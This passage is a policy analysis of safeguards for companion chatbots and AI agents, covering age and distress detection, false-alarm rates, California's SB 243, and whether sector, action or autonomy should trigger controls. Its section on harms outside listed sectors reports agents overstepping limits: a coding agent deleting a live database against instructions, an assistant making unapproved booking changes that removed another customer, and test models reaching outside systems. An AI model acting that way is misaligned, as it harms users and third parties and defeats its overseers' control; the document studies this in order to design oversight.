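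By then the company had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. Nolan (2025) reported the announcement in October 2025, along with a new age-checking system. The ban began on 25 November, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, and replaced a two-hour daily limit. It affected about 10% of the service's 20 million users. In the statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company mentioned concerns that open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That is a good reason to limit access as well as filter content, because a filter checks one message at a time and dependence can build up over thousands of individually harmless messages.

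Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chats up for sale along with the rest of the business. State attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Officials from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

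Character.ai says the winning bidder in its auction will not receive accounts or data from users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The exclusion only works if the company knows which users are under 18, and it may not protect someone who is now an adult but wrote the chats at 16.

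### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Operators may not let such a chatbot talk to anyone unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

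The crisis duty protects every user, but other duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. An operator can avoid these duties by not finding out who is a minor. Another California law partly closes this gap, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Developers must request an age signal from the operating system or app store, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age range even if they ignore the signal.

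SB 243 excludes bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity. It might still cover a household agent that pays a lonely widower's bills if the agent also chats with him every evening, but the law's specific duties don't limit what the agent can buy for him.

### When the system can also act

A chatbot that only talks makes no tool calls to hold for approval, so its operator has to filter replies, limit hours of use or exclude some users. A system that can also spend money, make bookings or send messages can do more damage, but software can prevent some of that damage more reliably than it can stop a harmful sentence.

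Suppose someone in a manic episode tells an agent at 3 a.m. to book £4,000 of flights and email a resignation to their employer. A chatbot could only encourage the plan, but an agent could carry it out within a minute. A rule that holds large purchases and resignations until the following afternoon would give the user time to cancel them. Like the caps and delays on household payments, this rule would work without anyone diagnosing the user.

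An agent that contacts other people about a vulnerable user can save a life, but a false alarm can bring police to the user's door or reveal a teenager's secret to a hostile parent. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided to stop taking it. If the agent phones the patient's daughter after every missed dose, it will sometimes report a deliberate choice as a medical problem. The agent should normally ask the patient first, and contact only people the patient has chosen. If there seems to be immediate danger, a trained person should review the conversation at once and be able to call for help without the user's consent.

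### How well software detects age

Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of 278 children, all under 13, to general-purpose AI models. The three models that answered judged the speaker to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recording. One of them was wrong in only 6.1% of answers under varied background noise, but over 27 attempts per child, it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once. An age check that allows unlimited retries is therefore much weaker than one would expect from its error rate.

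The results also depend on how the product treats a model's refusal to answer. For one model on short clips, 14.7% of checks would let a child through if the product treated every non-answer as a child, and 80.1% if it treated every non-answer as an adult. Treating non-answers as children is much safer, but it restricts some adults. The test included no adults, so it can't show how many.

In one case, a faulty software library garbled the recordings, and a model still gave confident age estimates averaging 37 for children whose average age was 7. This failure would have been almost invisible in ordinary use, so deployers should regularly send recordings of known speakers through the whole system, not just test the model before launch.

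Age detection from text can work better, at least on artificial data. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a detector on 1,665 synthetic Chinese conversations, half of them with minors. The detector found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults. If only 10% of users were minors, as at Character.AI, it would correctly flag about 90 of every 1,000 users and wrongly flag about 56, so 38% of its flags would be wrong.

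Human review might not fix this. Fifty adults who read 40 of the conversations, chosen to include many difficult ones, were right 72.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the detector alone to trigger high-stakes actions.

ChatGPT's age prediction uses signals such as when people use the service, how old their account is and the age they gave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Users it predicts are under 18 get ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids using romantic language or implying that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

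### How well software detects distress

The best measurements of distress detection come from Ash, a mental health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations without seeing the automatic results. Six (1%) involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash had given crisis information in all six, and an AI judge flagged them all, along with five other conversations that involved neither. With only six cases, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 54%. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker.

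The chatbot Ash has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm. An audit of 20,000 conversations found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed, but the chatbot itself had given crisis information in 77 of them. Two safeguards are worth having when they fail on different cases. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and the classifier did not react to later messages that used only the code.

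Ash gave potentially harmful replies to 0.4% of written prompts about suicide and self-harm, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2, which are general-purpose models. The GPT models have since been replaced by newer ones, and they were tested through the API, without the extra safeguards of a finished product.

A finished product can still miss obvious signs that a user is in danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and ChatGPT did not alert the parent. It also sent no alert in other conversations, some of which lasted an hour. These few trials don't give a miss rate. The threshold for alerts could be deliberately high,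 since each false alarm frightens a family, but a threshold that an hour of such talk doesn't reach is hard to defend.

### How many flags would be wrong?

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that caught 96.7% of the test cases involving suicide risk and correctly cleared 97.8% of the others. Only one flag in eight was wrong. But about 14% of the test cases involved suicide risk, which is far more than in ordinary use. If $b$ is the share of conversations with a real risk, $s$ the share of those the filter catches, and $f$ the share of the others it wrongly flags, then

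$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-b)f}{b\,s + (1-b)f}$$

For 10,000 conversations, with $s$ at 96.7% and $f$ at 2.2%, the results are:

| Share with a real risk | Real cases caught | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, as in the test | 1,354 | 189 | 12% |
| 1%, as in the Ash sample | 97 | 218 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 220 | 96% |

At 1%, more than two-thirds of flags are wrong, even with a very accurate filter. That is acceptable if the system responds to a flag by showing a helpline number, which delays a user who doesn't need it by a few seconds. The error rate is far too high to justify calling the police or freezing a bank card. A more serious response needs a second check by a better model or a trained person, and the deployer needs enough staff to handle the flags within minutes.

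### Strict defaults or triggered controls?

A deployer can apply strict controls to everyone or tighten them only when it detects signs of vulnerability. SB 243 does both, with a crisis protocol for all users and break reminders for known minors. Strict defaults protect people a detector would miss, but they restrict users who don't need them.

Let $v$ be the share of users who are vulnerable, $c$ the cost of the control to someone who doesn't need it, and $h$ the average harm it prevents for someone who does. Compared with a trigger, a strict default also restricts the other users whom the detector would have left alone, and also protects the vulnerable users whom it would have missed. The default is better when

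$$(1-v)(1-f)\,c < v\,(1-s)\,h$$

With 10% of users vulnerable and the error rates of Zhang and colleagues' detector, $h$ has to be about 90 times $c$. Holding a large first payment to a stranger for a day easily meets that threshold, because the delay is a minor nuisance and the payment could be someone's savings. Banning romantic role-play for all adults because some users are teenagers is much harder to justify, so an age check makes more sense. The formula leaves out the loss of privacy from running a detector, which is a further reason to prefer defaults.

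Defaults can also be too strict for the people they protect. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred any companion chatbot for children that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He worried that the bill could amount to a total ban, and argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely.

Controls triggered by a user's distress should begin gently and expire. An agent might first show a helpline, then ask whether the user still wants to make a purchase, then hold the purchase overnight. It should not block a rent payment or a doctor's appointment, because missing either could make the crisis worse.

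### Privacy, stigma and paternalism

Detecting vulnerability means examining private conversations or asking for identification. A list of people who are probably suicidal or deep in debt would also be valuable to a fraudster. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as admitting that its checks are a "privacy compromise for adults", though one the company considers worthwhile. The compromise may be justified for age checks, but promises about how data will be used later are weak protection. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep everything secret. Deployers should store only the resulting setting, such as "hold large purchases until Friday", and delete the evidence behind it so that the evidence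 can't be sold.

Labelling people as vulnerable can also humiliate them, and a teenager who expects an alert to go to a parent may stop mentioning self-harm. The FCA's view of vulnerability as a spectrum suggests a partial answer, which is to give everyone the same protections and neutral wording wherever possible. People also need a way to correct mistaken labels. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie, but users have no similar way to prove they aren't suicidal, so a distress flag should expire without requiring proof.

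The objection about paternalism is strongest for adults, who are entitled to make choices that others think foolish. A delay interferes with that right less than a ban does. Better still, people can choose their own controls while they are well. Someone with bipolar disorder could tell an agent to hold purchases above £300 for two days, and to wait two days after being asked before lifting that rule. Someone in the early stages of dementia could name a relative who sees large payments before they go out. Relatives sometimes steal, so the relative should be able to delay a payment but not make one or change who receives it.

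Excluding vulnerable people altogether would deny them benefits. Mills found that UK consumers most want AI to make financial decisions when choices are complex or high-stakes, including in debt advice. A person in debt may gain more than most from an agent that finds a cheaper tariff and pays the bills on time, as long as it can't take out another loan without their approval.

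## Should the trigger be the sector, the action or the agent's autonomy?

A shopping agent can spend a confused user's savings, even though shopping isn't on any list of high-risk uses. Sector lists are still the most common way to decide which AI systems need extra care. Security agencies prefer to look at what each action could do and whether anyone can undo it, while some researchers look at the agent's autonomy.

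### The three positions

Most lawmakers start from the sector, and so do the large developers in their usage policies. This makes the rules predictable. A company that sells recruitment software can look up recruitment in the EU AI Act before it writes any code, and it doesn't need to know which tools each customer will connect later. A sector test also covers crude systems. The software behind Robodebt had almost no autonomy, but people who faced a false debt needed reasons and an appeal just as much as they would have if a sophisticated agent had produced it. And some harms, such as the unfair ranking of job applicants, are nearly impossible to find by looking at one action at a time.

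In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to base safeguards on an agent's actions, classified by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say a person should approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they accept agreement between several agents, which seems a weak check if all the agents run on the same model.

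One of their scenarios shows what this approach can catch. A company's agent installs security patches and can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that might have exposed an intruder. It did exactly what the insider asked, so it showed no unusual independence, and the company could be in any sector. The agencies' remedy is to hold every request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

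Some software companies already base their controls on the action. TinyFish's *Commit distance* notes that GitLab's controls depend on whether a tool call reads, writes or deletes, and that by default GitHub's coding agent can't merge its own changes into a project. TinyFish, itself a software vendor, argues that autonomy measures only how much freedom a company has given an agent, while the damage depends on what the action affects and how much of that can be repaired.

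The case for looking at autonomy is that an agent free to choose its own means may find one that nobody foresaw. For example, the cyber agencies warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that together give a system more agency:

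- *Underspecification*: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Chan and colleagues prefer the word "agency" because a factory robot can run for a long time without an operator and still do only what its makers intended. They suggest society might agree on a threshold of agency above which a system could be barred from consequential sectors such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. They make this suggestion briefly and don't say where the threshold should be.

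In *Towards Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) object to fixed categories of any kind because a system can change after it is classified. They would place each system on three scales: decision authority (who really decides), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention) and accountability (who answers for the outcome). Regulators would set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence came in, much as a bank adjusts its credit cut-off in a recession.

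In one of Engin and Hand's examples, a fraud detection algorithm runs with little supervision. That may be fine if it only flags transactions for a person to review, but it needs stronger safeguards if it declines them by itself. The algorithm has the same process autonomy in both cases but more authority in the second, so Engin and Hand are closer to the action test than their emphasis on autonomy might suggest.

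### What agents do in practice

The best public evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which also found that experienced users approve fewer individual actions. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, rated each call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. These are some of the groups with the highest average risk or autonomy.

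| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks of a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

A trigger set at an autonomy of 7 would put strict controls on meeting reminders and none on medical records. These groups are extremes, so they don't show how risk and autonomy are related overall, only that one can be high while the other is low. The ratings are also rough. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and a risk of 2.2 would be surprisingly low for an agent trading with someone's savings.

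Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the study. Most sector lists therefore leave out the largest use of agents. The software company Cosmic reports that the study attributed 9.1% of calls to back-office automation and 4.0% to finance and accounting. Software's share of deployments is probably smaller than its share of calls, since a coding agent makes many calls per job.

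Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls would need approval for 8 of them, which a person could easily review. But agents can differ greatly from this average. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and a customer-service agent may send hundreds a day, most of them harmless. A deletion is reversible only if a backup exists, which Claude often couldn't have known from the call and its context. Anthropic also analysed each call separately, so the study doesn't measure how often several reversible steps together have an irreversible effect.

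About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and the shares have probably shifted since as agents have spread to other work.

The study also found a practical problem for autonomy tests. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so much of it probably came from users giving the agent more freedom. A rating made at a model's release would have missed this. Ratings also depend on which decisions an assessor counts. In another analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about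 how to carry out the plan, so an assessor who looked only at planning would miss how independent the agent was in carrying it out.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it. The conclusion is still consistent with requiring approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

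### Harms outside the listed sectors

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing. Lemkin restored the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. This is an action control because it keeps the agent from reaching and deleting live data, and a trigger based on sector would not have required it.

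A smaller case from August 2026 is in some ways more worrying because it harmed someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The harm was minor, but an assessment that covers only risks to the agent's own user would miss harm of this kind.

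In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing also gained access to outside organisations' systems. The EU's list of high-risk uses is little help with such incidents, because a model under test may not have an intended purpose in any sector yet. Separate rules in the AI Act require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control, but lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply before release.

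The European Commission believes they do. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, so it seems to be treating the Act as already applicable. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

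The case against applying the Act rests mainly on two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is hard to tell whether the second exemption covers an accidental escape, because the developer meant the test to stay inside the laboratory and it did not. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is product law, built around the moment a product reaches the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on models still in testing.

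Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on what else the company does with the model. Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include use for internal processes. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings that would bring internal use within the Act and tests them against the exemptions. These points make the exemption harder to claim for a model the company uses in its everyday work than for one it has only run in experiments.

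The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers do little about a model that isn't on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit, another researcher quoted by Soares, suggests that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. A laboratory can impose these limits itself, whatever the courts decide about the Act.

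### Four deployments under the three tests

The three tests often give different answers for the same agent. Consider these four:

- An agent ranks CVs for a recruiter, who makes the decisions. It can't contact applicants.
- An agent buys office supplies without asking, up to a total of €50 a day.
- An agent fixes bugs in an online shop and can change the live code and the customer database.
- An agent in a hospital assigns meeting rooms and operating theatres, and can move existing bookings.

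| Deployment | Sector test | Action test | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking agent | Strict: recruitment is a listed use | Light: it only writes a list | Light: the recruiter decides |
| Payment agent, €50 a day | Light: the EU does not list payments | Light: the possible loss is small | Strict: it chooses and pays by itself |
| Coding agent with production access | Light: software is not a listed sector | Strict: it can delete live data | Strict: it plans long tasks by itself |
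| Hospital room-booking agent | Strict if the list covers all of health care; light under the EU's list | Light for free rooms; strict for moving an operation | Light: it follows a set procedure |

The sector test gives the best answer for the CV-ranking agent. If 300 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 280, although the agent has taken no action that looks serious. The sector test shows that the deployment needs strong controls, but it doesn't point to the most useful one, the hold on rejections described earlier.

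The autonomy test is too strict for the payment agent. The threshold Chan and colleagues suggest could keep this agent out of finance, even though the most the company could lose in a day is €50. The action test gives a sensible result, but only because the cap applies to the daily total rather than to each payment.

The sector test does not cover the coding agent unless the provider markets it as a general-purpose system without excluding high-risk uses, or the software runs something like a water supply. The other two tests both lead to strict controls, but of different kinds. A test based on autonomy would naturally lead to supervising every step, which would remove most of the agent's value. Under a test based on the action, the agent can work freely on a copy of the shop and needs approval only to change the live version. That would have prevented Lemkin's loss with much less supervision.

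Whether a list of sectors or uses covers the hospital agent depends on its wording. Chan and colleagues name health care as a whole, which would include an agent that books meeting rooms. The EU lists narrower uses, such as emergency triage, and would probably leave the hospital agent out. Neither result is quite right, because the agent, like the gym assistant, might find a theatre for one surgeon by removing another surgeon's patient, and staff can restore the lost slot only if they notice before someone else takes it. The agent should be free to book empty rooms, but it should need approval from the staff responsible for a patient before it moves or cancels that patient's operation.

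### Combining the tests

Each test fails in some cases, so it makes sense to combine them, but how they are combined matters a great deal. The proposal by Chan and colleagues requires both high agency and a consequential sector, so it would miss the CV-ranking agent, which has little agency, and the coding agent, which is not in a consequential sector.

Engin and Hand suggest that risk tiers such as the EU's could set the minimum requirements, and their three scales could adjust oversight within each tier. This would work well for a lending agent that gradually gains authority. It would be less useful for the coding agent, which starts with almost no requirements to adjust.

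*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes a score instead. An assessor rates autonomy ($A$), reversibility ($R$), blast radius, meaning how far damage could spread ($B$), and how often the system's policy changes ($M$), each from 1 to 3, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = w_A A + w_R R + w_B B + w_M M$$

Each institution chooses its own weights, which add up to 1, and a score of 2.5 or more provisionally makes certain controls mandatory. Suppose the weights are equal and higher ratings mean more risk. An agent that can cause irreversible and widespread damage, but only on direct instructions and under rules that never change, scores (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.0, so those controls are not mandatory for it. The patching agent that deleted the firewall logs could easily be such a case. Canada's points total has the same weakness.

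A better rule would require strict controls if the agent can take an action that is serious and hard to undo, or if its output largely determines an important decision about a person. This would cover the CV-ranking agent, the coding agent and the moving of operations, and leave the payment agent with its cap. Four examples can't prove that the rule is right, and people will disagree about what counts as "serious" or "largely determines".

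Autonomy still matters under this rule, but it mainly affects how tight the controls need to be. An agent that works for 45 minutes without stopping can do more damage before anyone looks than one that stops after each step, so it needs lower caps and faster alerts. Autonomy also affects whether an assessor can trust the list of tools. If an agent writes and runs its own scripts, the assessor should assume it can do whatever its credentials allow.

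### When an agent gains a tool or a task

All these tests depend on someone noticing that the agent has changed. Suppose the hospital gives its room-booking agent a tool that sorts the waiting list for emergency treatment by urgency. The agent now helps with triage, which the EU does list.

Action controls handle this case best, because software can keep a new tool unavailable until someone has written a rule for it. The cyber agencies similarly recommend that agents start with limited access and gain more in stages, and that designers prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from taking on riskier work on its own. They would also forbid agents from changing their own permissions.

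It is harder to notice when an agent uses an existing tool for a new task. An agent that emails a company's newsletter can also email rejections to job applicants without any change to its list of tools. The company can prevent this by tying the permission to the task, so that the agent can send only the newsletter template, and only to subscribers. A recruiter who wants the agent to email applicants then has to request a new permission, which gives someone a reason to reconsider the risk.

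People sometimes start relying on an agent more even though its tools and task stay the same. Engin and Hand give the example of doctors who trust an advisory system so much that they rarely override it, which gives the system real authority that nobody formally granted. They suggest auditing how often staff override the system. If recruiters changed the agent's ranking for 30% of vacancies in the first month and for 2% a year later, either the ranking has improved or they have stopped checking it. The employer can find out which by planting a few obviously bad rankings.

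Engin and Hand say that nobody has yet developed validated measures for their three scales. They also expect the objection that thresholds that change would leave companies unsure of their obligations, and reply that companies would at least know the current thresholds and the process for changing them. That may not reassure a company facing fines, so fixed categories probably suit the law better. A deployer that sets thresholds for its own agents doesn't have this problem, and it can easily measure the override rate even without a full theory of authority.

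Software can also make reassessment hard to forget. When a person approves a deployment, the checkpoint can record the model version, the instructions and the list of tools. If any of these later change, the checkpoint can hold the agent's serious actions until someone approves the change. The record would not capture growing reliance on the agent, so the approval should also expire after a fixed period, such as six months.
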